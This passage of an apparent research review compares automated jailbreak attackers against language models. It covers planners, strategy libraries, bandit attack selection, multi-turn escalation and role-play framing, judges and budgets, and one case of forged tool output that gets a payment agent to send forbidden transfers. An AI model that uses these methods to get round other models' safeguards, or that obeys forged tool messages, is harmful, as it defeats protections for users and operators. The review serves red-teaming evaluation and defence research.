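| Mean | 72.1% | 44.0% |

Qiao and colleagues gave both systems the same attacker model and judge, but the comparison is still flawed because there is no evidence that the systems had equal budgets. Before the final test, EvoFlint's settings allow 225 trial conversations per category, or 1,350 per target, which is about 8.5 for every behavior tested. In the final test, EvoFlint draws on all the plans stored for a category (between four and ten for GPT-4o), so a behavior may get several more attempts. X-Teaming ran with its standard settings, and Qiao and colleagues don't report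 how many conversations it used.

EvoFlint's plans may also have evolved on the same 159 behaviors used to test it. Evaluating a plan requires a concrete goal, and Qiao and colleagues describe no others. If so, the 72.1% partly measures how well EvoFlint fits the goals its plans evolved on. STAR, by contrast, used separate questions for training and testing.

X-Teaming finished 155 of the 159 behaviors on GPT-5.4 but only 94 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It broke 20% of those 94 and would have needed to break 38 of the remaining 65, or 58%, to match EvoFlint on Claude, which is unlikely unless the remaining behaviors were much easier. X-Teaming and EvoFlint attacked the same Qwen model, but the other five rivals attacked Qwen3.5-27B, so their Qwen scores and overall means aren't directly comparable with EvoFlint's.

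X-Teaming's score depends heavily on its setup. Li and colleagues, who designed Mastermind, measured X-Teaming at 81% on GPT-4o with 200 HarmBench behaviors, about 19 points above its score in the EvoFlint test. That gap is more than half of EvoFlint's lead on GPT-4o.

A language model also filled the archive at the start with plans based on published attacks, including the gradual escalation of Crescendo and the invented characters of ActorAttack. Qiao and colleagues give no score for these plans before evolution, so their results can't separate the benefit of evolving new plans from that of having many known ones available.

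The results by category are more informative about the targets than about the attackers. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, EvoFlint succeeded on 0% of chemical and biological behaviors, 9% of illegal activities and 91% of cybercrime. Against GPT-5.4, the corresponding rates were 47%, 36% and 88%.

Qiao and colleagues published no such profile for any rival method, although they could have, since HarmBench labels its behaviors by category. X-Teaming may have been strong and weak in the same categories, with a lower success rate overall. Several of the plans Qiao and colleagues describe for GPT-4o also look related. One presents the request as a plant-safety review, another as market research and a third as a historian's analysis. A single tendency to comply with requests that state a respectable purpose could explain all three.

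### Adding a planner while keeping the goal

Mastermind also combines strategies, but first it extracts them from successful conversations with a practice model. To attack a new goal, it starts with combinations that worked on similar goals, mixes the better ones, and adds or removes a few strategies at random. The planner turns the selected strategies into a plan. Li and colleagues collected the strategies on 200 goals separate from the test set, which avoids EvoFlint's possible overlap between the two.

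In an ablation of Mastermind against GPT-5 on 50 HarmBench goals, the executor alone succeeded on 30%. Adding the planner raised this to 46%, then adding the controller raised it to 56%, and adding the strategy library raised it to 66%. Mastermind's executor receives the goal along with the plan, unlike the executor in Belaire and colleagues' ablation, so it should still have the goal when the planner is removed.

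The planner's 16-point gain equals eight goals. If the two runs were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about −3 to +35 points. Both runs used the same goals, so a goal-by-goal comparison could be more precise, but Li and colleagues report only the totals.

A bigger problem is that the planner (DeepSeek V3) and the executor (Gemma 3 27B) are different models, so adding the planner also adds another model's knowledge and reasoning. When Li and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the planner instead, success against GPT-5 fell from about 65% to about 30%, the same as the executor alone had achieved in the ablation. The choice of planning model can matter as much as having a planner. A fair comparison would use a flat attacker in which DeepSeek V3 writes the messages itself, with the same number of attempts.

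It is also uncertain how much the library helps. In the test of components, Mastermind achieved 56% without it. In a separate test of library size, it achieved about 36% with no strategies and 66% with all of them. The library therefore added about 10 or 30 points, depending on which result without it is the baseline. Neither test shows which goals the added strategies helped achieve or what fault made them work.

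### Choosing among fixed attacks

RedTWIZ shows how much a planner can raise success without creating any new attacks. Its planner chooses from a fixed set of attack types for making coding assistants produce malicious code or explanations. It treats this as a bandit problem, in which a player learns which of several slot machines pays out most often. The planner that the team chose picks the attack with the highest value of

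μᵢ + c × √(ln n / nᵢ),

where μᵢ is the attack's success rate so far, nᵢ is how often the planner has used it, n is the total number of attempts, and c sets how much to explore. Suppose that, after 100 attempts, one attack has worked 30 times in 50 and another once in five. With c equal to 2, their values are about 1.21 and 2.12, so the planner tries the second again despite its lower success rate. This rule is called the upper confidence bound, or UCB.

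*RedTWIZ* compares three learning planners with one that takes the attacks in turn. Each planner had the same seven attack types, with 200 attempts to gather information and another 200 that counted towards its results. One learning planner, epsilon-greedy, usually picks the best attack so far and otherwise picks at random. Another, Thompson sampling, picks attacks according to how likely each is to be the best.

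| Target | Attacks in turn | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 85.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 87.0% |

On Claude, the best planner that learned which attacks to use succeeded more than twice as often as the one that takes attacks in turn. Both could use the same attacks, so the gain comes from repeating what works. Concentrating on successful attacks can reduce coverage. On Llama, Thompson sampling used one attack type in 121 of its 200 counted attempts and never used two others. The team chose UCB, despite its lower score on Claude, because it spread its attempts more evenly.

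One of the attack types, Red-DAT, has a trained planner that researchers can switch off while the model that writes the messages still sees the goal. Switching the planner on raised success by 1 to 5.25 points across four targets. This effect is much smaller than the one in Belaire and colleagues' ablation, where removing the planner also removed the goal. However, the two planners are not equivalent, because Red-DAT's steers with numbers rather than a written strategy.

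RedTWIZ also competed in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in which university teams attacked and defended coding assistants. In the second tournament, its UCB planner had 200 attempts against each of five anonymous defenders, and it split them among attacks very differently from one defender to another. It used 127 on code translation against Defender 3, which worked 63% of the time. Against Defender 4, it used 73 on code translation and 48 on Red-DAT, which succeeded 76.7% and 66.7% of the time, respectively.

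The planner did not always favor the best attack. Against Defender 1, it made 111 attempts with an attack based on ordinary coding requests, which worked 25.2% of the time, and 69 with code translation, which worked 43.5% of the time. The most-used attack wasn't the most successful against Defenders 2 and 5 either. This may be because the planner learned from RedTWIZ's own judges, while the final scores followed Amazon's annotation rules.

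These tournament results can't isolate the planner's effect, because RedTWIZ never faced the same defenders with and without it. RedTWIZ's success rate rose from 27.83% in the first tournament to 34.93% in the second, but in between it gained a planner and went from four attack types to seven, and the defenders changed too. By the third tournament, RedTWIZ had added a second planner to choose the kind of malicious code to request, but the defenders had become more resistant and its success rate fell to 12.29%.

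## Complete attackers compared under equal budgets and judges

Qiao and colleagues reported that EvoFlint scored far higher than X-Teaming, but gave no evidence that the two had equal budgets. This problem is common in comparisons of complete attackers. Each attacker comes with its own retry limit and often its own judge, so a higher score can reflect a better design, a longer search or a more lenient judge. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran five multi-turn attackers under common limits in their testing framework, MT-JailBench. X-Teaming and Crescendo are the most useful pair to compare, because X-Teaming has a planner and Crescendo always uses the same strategy.

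### A planner and a fixed strategy

X-Teaming's planner writes a set of strategies, each with a persona, a setting, an approach and a plan for every turn. An executor, which Rahman and colleagues call the attacker, writes each message from the plan and the conversation so far. A verifier scores every reply from 1 to 5. If the score doesn't beat the best so far, a prompt optimizer rewrites the message using three calls to a language model: the first describes the message's weakness, the second turns that criticism into advice, and the third applies it. If the conversation ends without success, X-Teaming starts another with a different strategy.

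Crescendo has no planner. It uses the same written instructions for every conversation, including examples of how to escalate. Against the shop's assistant, it might send a question about how online shops run promotions, then a request for more about something the assistant mentioned, then a request for an example from this shop. In the MT-JailBench version, Crescendo rewrites a message only after a flat refusal (a score of 1) and otherwise moves to the next turn.

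The two attackers therefore differ in where their strategies come from, how they write messages, how they repair weak ones and when they retry. MT-JailBench treats these as four separate modules, called attack strategy, prompt generation, prompt refinement and flow control, and treats the judge as a fifth. Researchers can swap one module without changing the others. Zhang and colleagues tested the attackers on 159 HarmBench goals. Qwen2.5-32B wrote every attacker's messages, and GPT-4o did all the judging.

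### How the controls changed the ranking

An interaction is one message to the target and the target's reply. With settings based on the original papers, each attacker had up to 50 interactions per goal, and X-Teaming could try up to ten strategies. The common cap allowed 10 interactions over at most five turns, with up to three retries per turn and no restart after a failed conversation. Under the cap, X-Teaming's success rate fell by 16 to 31 percentage points across four targets. Crescendo's fell by 3 points on one target and rose by up to 5 on the others.

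Zhang and colleagues also tried counting an attack as successful only if three judges agreed. At the original budgets, this lowered Crescendo's success rate by 5 to 9 points and X-Teaming's by 11 to 19. The rates of some other attackers fell much more. For example, FITD, which escalates along a path written in advance, dropped from 86.8% to 17.6% on GPT-4o. However, all three judges were GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may make the same mistakes.

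The table shows X-Teaming's lead over Crescendo in percentage points. A negative number means that Crescendo led.

| Target | One judge, original budgets | Three judges, original budgets | Three judges, 10 interactions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | +13.7 | +7.8 | −7.5 |
| GPT-5 | +32.5 | +18.7 | +6.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | +17.6 | +14.5 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | +15.6 | +6.7 | −6.9 |

Stricter judging reduced X-Teaming's lead but left it ahead on every target. The cap then put Crescendo ahead on three of the four targets, while X-Teaming still led on GPT-5, with 25.2% against 18.3%. On GPT-4o, Crescendo rose from fourth to first among the five attackers.

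The final gaps are only 7 to 12 goals out of 159, or about 4 to 8 percentage points. If the runs were independent samples, a gap would need to be about 9 to 11 points to stand out from chance. Crescendo achieved eight more goals on GPT-4o when its budget shrank, and since fewer retries shouldn't help, chance can produce a difference of that size. The controlled comparison is therefore good evidence that X-Teaming's original lead depended on its budget, but weak evidence that Crescendo is better.

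### What the cap took from the planner

The same cap restricted X-Teaming more than Crescendo, because without fresh starts X-Teaming could use only one plan per goal. The test therefore measured whether one plan written by a model beats Crescendo's standing instructions, but not whether having other plans available helps.

X-Teaming also uses up interactions faster. It normally advances only when the score improves, so a turn whose score never improves takes four interactions, and it reaches the cap of ten during the third such turn. Crescendo's scores barely changed with a larger budget because it never starts a new conversation, even with 50 interactions.

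Zhang and colleagues later tested both attackers with 20 interactions per goal, still without fresh starts. Together with the earlier results, these tests show how each attacker's success rate, according to the judge that scores from 1 to 5, changes with a larger budget.

| Target | Crescendo: 10 | Crescendo: 20 | Crescendo: 50 | X-Teaming: 10 | X-Teaming: 20 | X-Teaming: 50, ten strategies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
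| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 78.6% | 74.2% | 71.7% | 81.8% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5 | 24.8% | 25.2% | 24.1% | 31.8% | 32.7% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.0% | 68.6% | 72.3% | 69.2% | 74.2% | 89.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.9% | 57.9% | 61.0% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 76.6% |

With 20 interactions, X-Teaming overtook Crescendo on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, so which attacker ranks higher on those targets depends on the interaction cap. On every target except GPT-4o, X-Teaming gained most between 20 and 50 interactions, when it could also change strategy. The gain could come from different strategies or just from more conversations.

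Attackers allowed the same number of interactions can also differ in how much computing they use. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted the calls each attacker makes to outside models. For a ten-turn conversation, Crescendo makes 20 calls, while X-Teaming makes between 11 and 53, depending on how often it has to rewrite a message.

### One strategy many times, or many strategies once

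To separate the effect of varying strategies from the effect of running more conversations, Zhang and colleagues gave Crescendo fresh starts, which it normally lacks. They ran each attacker up to 15 times per goal, stopping once it achieved the goal. X-Teaming used a different strategy on each run, while Crescendo kept its single strategy and used a high randomness setting to vary its conversations. Both used X-Teaming's refinement and flow control.

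Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming improved more slowly and ended at about the same level, so its list of distinct strategies didn't let it achieve noticeably more goals. This fits the reachability argument that a flat attacker can find the same failures if it searches long enough, though here Crescendo, the flat attacker, needed fewer runs than X-Teaming.

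The two attackers' messages also varied by about the same amount. Zhang and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar the prompts were across different runs at the same goal. On GPT-4o, opening messages had an average similarity of 0.81 for Crescendo and 0.77 for X-Teaming, so the planner made the openings slightly more varied. Averaged over all turns, the figures were 0.815 and 0.809 on GPT-4o, and both were 0.784 on Llama 3 70B. X-Teaming's conversations seem to become more alike as they approach the goal, whichever persona they begin with.

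*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) emphasizes that repeated runs count as separate attempts only if they differ. If neither the attacker nor the target behaves randomly, 15 runs will be identical. One check is to divide the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts; the ratio should be close to 1. Zhang and colleagues don't report this ratio, but Crescendo's randomness setting and the similarity scores suggest that its runs were not identical.

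*Depth, Not Breadth* also gives a way to compare attackers at every budget from one set of runs. If k of M stored runs succeeded, the chance that N of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 3 of 15 runs worked, a tester who made only five of them would have had a 74% chance of success. Zhang and colleagues' data don't allow this calculation because they stopped working on each goal after its first success.

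The experiment is limited evidence against planners for two reasons. First, people designed Crescendo's strategy, and it was already known to work well. Sampling a poor strategy 15 times might achieve very little. A planner could still be useful when nobody knows a good strategy yet, for example against a new type of target.

Second, "escalate gradually" is a broad strategy. An executor following it could write as a historian in one conversation and as a novelist in the next, which X-Teaming would list as two strategies. Crescendo may therefore have used some of the same approaches as X-Teaming without naming them. If so, the experiment shows that an attacker can get variety without a planner, but not that variety is unimportant.

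Zhang and colleagues conclude that what matters is whether an attacker produces good conversations that "expose distinct failure modes". But they measured success and prompt similarity, neither of which shows how many distinct failures the conversations exposed.

### Recombining the parts

Zhang and colleagues also tested which modules contribute most. They replaced Crescendo's modules one at a time with other attackers' versions and ran each variant against GPT-4o. Replacing the prompt generator reduced success substantially. Changing the refinement or flow control made less difference, although X-Teaming's versions of both helped. They therefore combined Crescendo's prompt generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control to make CrescendoX.

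CrescendoX had a higher success rate than both of its sources, Crescendo and X-Teaming, on 19 of 21 targets. On Qwen 3.5 Flash, it achieved 65.4% of goals, compared with 28.3% for Crescendo and 23.3% for X-Teaming. On GPT-5, the figures were 38.7%, 25.2% and 32.7%. The two exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, where Crescendo did best and X-Teaming achieved only 3.1% and 0.6% of goals.

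CrescendoX has no planner, yet it beat X-Teaming on all 21 targets. So in these tests, the useful parts of X-Teaming were the execution-level ones that repair a weak message and decide when to try again. Much of a hierarchical attacker's success may come from feedback that a flat attacker could use just as well.

This doesn't show the planner is useless. X-Teaming again had only one strategy per goal, so its planner could not propose another. Replacing the prompt generator also changed the instructions for writing messages, and X-Teaming's plans might have been good but badly carried out. A cleaner test would give X-Teaming's plans to Crescendo's message writer.

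A different problem with comparing CrescendoX to Crescendo is that CrescendoX probably used more interactions. Both could use up to 20, but Crescendo retries only after a flat refusal, while CrescendoX retries whenever the score fails to improve. The same judge guided the attacks and decided whether they had succeeded, so every extra reply was another chance for an error in the attacker's favor.

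Feng and colleagues measured how often such a judge changes its verdict. They took replies that the judge in Crescendo or X-Teaming had scored as successes, ending the attack, and had the same judge score them again. X-Teaming's judge gave the same verdict 92.0% of the time and Crescendo's 82.8%. When Crescendo's judge changed its verdict, the new score was usually 0 out of 100. MT-JailBench uses a version of X-Teaming's judge for both attackers. Any attacker that stops at the first favorable verdict will record some successes that the same judge might reverse on a second run. A tester can reduce this problem by having a separate judge score the final replies.

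### An agent with a catalog of tactics

The most favorable result for a higher-level controller comes from *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026). They built an agent to generate examples of harmful conversations for training a misuse detector. The agent attacks a target and decides at each point how to intervene. They compared it with PAIR on 100 harmful cybersecurity objectives, using Reflection AI's model Beam as the target.

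Both attackers used the same language model, faced the same defenses and were scored by the same judge. With 256 queries per objective, the agent achieved 84% of the objectives and PAIR achieved 54%. With 100 objectives, that gap is too large to be due to chance. The agent needed 30 queries per objective to reach 50%, and PAIR needed 131.

But the agent had more tools and more information than PAIR. It could hold a conversation over several turns, return to an earlier point and try a different continuation. Where the setup allowed, it could also change the results returned by the target's tools. Its instructions included a catalog of attack tactics. PAIR has only its three instruction templates, and it sends single messages to a target that has no memory of earlier ones.

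PAIR's settings may have put it at a further disadvantage. Alfano and colleagues ran it with one restart and up to 256 rounds, whereas Chao and colleagues ran many short streams in parallel, which gives it more fresh starts. Over 256 rounds, an attacker may get stuck revising the same few ideas.

The agent also probably doesn't count as hierarchical, because the same model chooses a tactic and writes the message, as in GOAT, which is flat by the definition used here. Alfano and colleagues have a larger system that combines the agent with PAIR and other attack methods, but they tested the agent alone. The result therefore shows that a better-equipped attacker achieves more objectives, but it doesn't show the value of choosing among attack methods. To learn whether a separate planner helps, researchers would have to compare a flat attacker and a hierarchical one with the same tools and catalog.

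### Attackers trained without a list of strategies

SEMA gives the attacker no list of strategies at all. Feng and colleagues first train a model to write numbered sequences of messages, using examples that it generated itself. They then run each sequence on a practice target and reward the attacker based on the target's last reply:

R = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail).

A model scores each of the three quantities from 0 to 1. Alignment measures how well the reply matches the original goal, and it multiplies the rest, so an irrelevant reply gets no reward. For example, if the goal is to get the shop's discount code and the assistant reveals the shop's supplier prices in great detail instead, alignment is 0 and so is the reward. A reply with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 gets a reward of 0.63.

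SEMA is instructed to ask for the same thing in a different way over several turns, but it has to find those ways itself.

In the first set of tests, SEMA achieved an average of 75.0% of HarmBench goals across three targets, compared with 40.9% for Crescendo and 37.3% for X-Teaming. The comparison was unfair to Crescendo and X-Teaming, which both work by responding to the target. Feng and colleagues had them write their messages in conversation with one fixed model and reused those messages on the other targets.

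When testing SEMA-Auto, Feng and colleagues ran the rival attackers on each target directly. X-Teaming's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B was then 50.3%, compared with 22.0% in the earlier tests. Unlike SEMA, SEMA-Auto reads the target's replies, and it decides when to stop. With reinforcement learning alone, the attacker soon learned either to stop every time or never to stop, so Feng and colleagues trained the stopping decision separately on labeled examples.

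SEMA-Auto had the highest success rate on HarmBench, averaging 82.2% over five targets, compared with 67.4% for SEMA, 52.2% for X-Teaming and 42.8% for Crescendo. It used a 7-billion-parameter model, while X-Teaming used GPT-4.1 to plan and a 32-billion-parameter model to write. SEMA-Auto and Crescendo were allowed ten turns, while SEMA and X-Teaming were allowed seven. The higher limit is unlikely to explain SEMA-Auto's result, since it used fewer than four turns on average.

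Training matters more. SEMA-Auto was trained against Llama 3.1 8B, and it also succeeded against similar targets but not against the most resistant ones. Feng and colleagues then trained a separate version against each of those.

| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | SEMA-Auto, trained on Llama 3.1 8B | SEMA-Auto, trained on this target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-oss-120B | 47.2% | 17.0% | 10.1% | 80.5% |
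| GPT-5.4 | 9.4% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 53.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.8% | 6.3% | Not reported | 38.4% |

SEMA-Auto did far better than X-Teaming and Crescendo after practicing on the target, but without practice it did about as badly as X-Teaming and worse than Crescendo. The reported settings imply about 35,000 practice conversations per target (416 requests with 28 conversations each, repeated three times), while X-Teaming had none. A cap on queries during the test excludes these practice conversations, although they are part of the attacker's budget.

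These results show that a flat attacker can learn to break targets on which an untrained planner almost always fails. We can't tell from them whether training works better without a planner, because nobody trained a planner and executor on the same 35,000 conversations.

The choice of judge also affects these scores. A stricter judge lowered the trained SEMA-Auto's success rate from 66.0% to 28.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 38.4% to 18.9% on GPT-6 Astra, but SEMA-Auto was still well ahead of Crescendo and X-Teaming on both models.

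### Equal scores, possibly different failures

Two attackers with similar success rates may have achieved different goals. On GPT-4o, with both controls in place, Crescendo achieved 107 of the 159 goals and X-Teaming achieved 95. They could have as few as 43 achieved goals in common or as many as 95, so X-Teaming may have achieved all 52 of the goals that Crescendo missed, or none of them.

No published study appears to report this overlap for a planner-based attacker and a flat one. The researchers have the data, since they had to record which goals each attacker achieved to calculate the success rates. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends a similar measure for versions of one attack. The measure compares the number of goals that at least one version achieves with the number that the best version achieves. A large gap means the versions succeed on different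 goals.

Such a gap can also arise by chance. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of achieving each goal. Two runs will each achieve about half the goals, but together they will achieve about three quarters. About half of each run's successes will be on goals that the other run missed, even though the attacker is the same. Researchers should therefore compare the overlap between Crescendo and X-Teaming with the overlap between two runs of Crescendo.

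Even a goal that only one attacker achieves may not involve a new kind of failure. Feng and colleagues describe two goals that SEMA achieved and every rival missed. In one conversation, SEMA began with general questions and gradually made them more specific, which is Crescendo's strategy. In the other, it claimed to be researching a novel, which is close to the role-play that PAIR uses. The rivals may have missed these goals through bad luck, or because they reused messages written for a different model.

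Conversely, two attackers that achieve exactly the same goals may exploit different faults. The false staff claim and the receipt request, for example, each exposed the shop's discount code through a different fault.

Zhang and colleagues' repeated runs would be a good place to start looking for a difference. Crescendo failed all 15 runs on some goals, and X-Teaming may have achieved some of these. Fifteen failures are still compatible with a success chance of up to 18% per run, so Crescendo would need many more attempts at those goals before anyone could say it was unlikely to achieve them. If it kept failing, the repair test could show whether X-Teaming's successes on those goals had a different cause.

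## Whether failures found in long conversations are a separate kind

The shop's assistant might refuse a direct request for the discount code, yet give it to a customer who complains about a bill, asks how discounts work and then requests a corrected receipt. None of those messages looks harmful on its own. Some researchers therefore argue that multi-turn attacks expose a separate weakness that no single message can reveal.

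Attackers may find these failures because of the conversation's length rather than because they split strategy from execution. Hierarchical attackers are often credited with finding them because most hold conversations, but flat attackers such as Crescendo and SEMA do too. The failures may not be a separate kind either. In most of the tests so far, a single message could often cause the same failure once someone knew what to write, although finding that message may have taken a conversation.

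### Human testers and automated attacks

For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat window. Up to three testers tried each of 240 HarmBench goals, and each tester had up to 30 minutes per goal. The researchers compared the testers with six automated attacks that send only one message, including PAIR.

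| Defense | Human testers | Best automated attack | At least one of six automated attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The study's best-known result is that people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses that automated attacks beat less than 10% of the time. This is true of LAT and CYGNET, but the 0% success rates for automated attacks on CYGNET come from its developers' own tests, which may have given the model different instructions.

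The human attacks differed from the automated ones in more than the number of turns. Human testers could send as many messages as they liked within the time limit and choose among three randomness settings. The automated attacks ran with default settings, and Crescendo was not among them because its code was not yet public. A person limited to one message might also have beaten PAIR. The researchers caution against a direct comparison and suggest limiting testers to one message in future work.

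About 92% of the successful attacks on HarmBench goals took more than one turn, but the testers had no reason to look for shorter attacks. They labeled each success with its main tactic. In 32 of 124 successes against circuit breakers, that tactic was a series of turns that seem harmless in isolation but add up to a harmful request, which matches the claimed weakness exactly. Other common tactics, such as disguising harmful words or presenting a request as fiction, can fit in one message.

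### More turns are also more tries

Using the same attacker for single-turn and multi-turn tests avoids comparing human attackers with automated ones. *AutoAdv* (2025) describes an automated attacker that succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five. The paper attributes the gain to the attacker's use of earlier replies and to a gradual weakening of the target's defenses.

An attacker with five turns also has five chances to succeed. If each message independently had a 35% chance of success, at least one of five separate messages would succeed 88% of the time, slightly more often than the five-turn attacker did. Retries would help less in practice, because some goals are much harder than others. Even so, the fair comparison for a five-turn conversation is five separate messages.

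### The same conversations in one message

A more direct test is to put only the attacker's messages from a successful attack conversation into one message. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, did this with the 537 successful conversations that Li, Han and colleagues had published. They used three fixed layouts and kept the attacker's messages in order. They tested these messages on four models, which were different from the defended models that the testers had attacked.

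| Target | Original conversation | Each layout alone | Best of three layouts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |

The rewrites' headline success rates range from 70.6% to 95.9%, up to 17.5 percentage points above those of the original conversations. These rates count a rewrite as successful if any of its three layouts worked, while each original conversation was run only once. Running the originals three times would probably have raised their success rates too.

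Without that advantage, single messages and conversations did about equally well. The single message did better than the original conversation in six of the twelve combinations of layout and target, and worse in the other six. Single messages averaged 78.5%, compared with 76.8% for the original conversations. On Llama 3 70B, all three layouts did worse than the conversation.

However, when Ha and colleagues counted only answers with the highest possible harm score, the single message did worse than the conversation in ten of the twelve combinations. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of conversations produced such an answer, compared with 15.6% to 22.9% of the rewrites. A rewrite requires the target to answer every question at once, which may leave less room for detail on the harmful one.

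A few tactics also seemed to need more than one turn. For example, an attacker can't tell the target to carry on after a refusal until the target has refused. Ha and colleagues found that this tactic depended on having several turns, while burying a request among irrelevant instructions worked better in one message.

These results are strong evidence that a single message can cause failures that people find in conversation. They don't show that an attacker limited to single messages would have found those failures, because every rewrite started from a conversation that had already succeeded. They also don't show whether the rewrites would have worked against the four defenses that the testers originally beat, which were the reason for suspecting a separate weakness.

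### Expressing a failure and discovering it

A failure is expressible in one message if some single message causes it. It is discoverable with single messages if an attacker who sends only one message per conversation would find it within a realistic budget.

Suppose a customer complains to the shop's assistant, and the assistant mentions in its reply that corrected receipts have a notes field. She then asks for a receipt with that field filled in, and the assistant copies its hidden instructions into it. Her last message would have worked by itself, but without the earlier reply she might never have thought of the notes field. The fault is in how the assistant fills in receipts, so one repair would prevent the leak whether she sent the whole conversation or only the last message. A tester who only sent single messages might have missed the fault.

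Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured how much of a successful conversation an attack still needs after the attacker has found it. They took successful attacks by X-Teaming and by TROJail, a trained multi-turn attacker. They then removed messages from the beginning and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation where the target wrote new replies. If the original attack scored v and its last k messages score ṽₖ, the effective horizon is

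H = the smallest k for which ṽₖ ≥ v − ε,

where ε is a small allowed drop in the score. If the last two messages of a five-message attack are enough, H is 2 and the ratio of H to the original length is 0.4.

The average ratio for two-message attacks was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. A two-message attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so the final message alone was enough in about 54% of X-Teaming's attacks and 64% of TROJail's. In a larger test with 111 successful five-message attacks by X-Teaming, the average ratio was 0.51, which is equivalent to between two and three messages.

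These figures could be too high because Wei and colleagues didn't rewrite the messages, and an attack that needed its last three messages might still fit into one if reworded. The figures could also be too low because the researchers tried several lengths and took the shortest that worked, so a lucky reply or a judging error could make an attack seem to need fewer messages than it did.

The unnecessary messages may still have helped the attacker work out what to send later. TROJail normally gives every message in a successful attack equal credit for the outcome. When Wei and colleagues reduced the credit for messages before the effective horizon, the attacker improved in all nine tests, by an average of 6.9 points. Removing that credit entirely made it worse in four of the nine, which suggests that the early messages contributed something.

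Keeping those messages in the conversation can make an attack less effective, however. When an X-Teaming attack had failed after five turns, Wei and colleagues returned to its highest-scoring point and continued for five more turns. Restarting with the full history raised success by an average of 10.5 points across six targets, while restarting with only the messages needed to recover the score raised it by 17.4. Finding the shorter history took extra replays, so the budgets weren't equal. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a long conversation steadily wears down a target's defenses.

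### A repair that stopped only the single messages

The best evidence for a separate class comes from an experiment close to the repair test. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, attacked Llama 3 8B with and without a defense called circuit breakers. This defense retrains a model so that harmful text produces different internal activations, which disrupts the answer. They used automated Crescendo on ten goals, with 20 attempts at each.

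Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of attempts on the original model and 54.2% on the defended one. The defense's developers had reported that it cut the average success of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. The two studies used different goals and judges, but those differences probably don't explain so large a gap. The defense stopped nearly all the single-turn attacks but few of the conversations, which suggests at least two classes of failure.

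The number of turns doesn't seem to make failures found in long conversations a separate kind. Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted each of five successful attack conversations into a single message, including the target's earlier replies. The attacks generally still worked, and the target's internal activations were almost the same as before. The defense therefore seems to miss harmful requests surrounded by a lot of innocent context, whether that context arrives in one message or several. Five hand-made examples are too few to estimate how often this holds.

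To see what the context changes, they trained small classifiers to tell harmful from benign text based on the model's activations. They showed the model the same harmful answer with more or less of the preceding conversation. With more earlier turns included, the classifiers labeled less of the answer as harmful, and the largest drop usually came from adding one earlier exchange. The classifiers had learned from single-turn examples, so they may have picked up some difference other than harmfulness.

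Pasting a whole conversation into one message is an impractical attack because the attacker has to write the target's replies, which the target would supply in a real conversation. This is another reason a failure that could be triggered with one message can be much easier to reach over several.

The target's replies did not always matter. When Bullwinkel and colleagues prevented them from influencing the final answer, classifiers labeled more of that answer as harmful in some conversations, but there was little difference in others. *Defensive M2S* (2026) describes a safety filter that uses only the user's messages, combined into one text for training. Such a filter could catch the complaint and the receipt request together, but it would miss an attack whose meaning depends on something the assistant wrote.

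### One technique behind a hundredfold gap

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) compared single messages with whole conversations, using attacks from a public competition. Competitors tried to make an AI payment agent send money to recipients its rules did not allow. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attacks against 14 models, once with the attacker's full sequence of messages and once with only the last message. An attack counted as successful if a forbidden transfer went through, so the result didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

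The table covers the three levels of the competition that allowed some recipients and forbade others. Each replay is one attack on one model.

| Technique | Last message only | Full sequence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text formatted as data or tool output | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
| Claims of authority | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| Direct requests for a transfer | 1 of 13,188 | 3 of 12,730 |
| All other techniques | 3 of 5,067 | 2 of 4,939 |

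Almost all of the difference comes from one technique. The other rows together have 9 successes with single messages and 18 with full sequences, out of more than 35,000 replays each. In 111 of the first row's 112 successes, the attacker had forged a message from the agent's verification tool claiming that the recipient had already passed a check. All of these attacks came from eight competition sessions, so the hundredfold gap reflects one idea that a few people used repeatedly.

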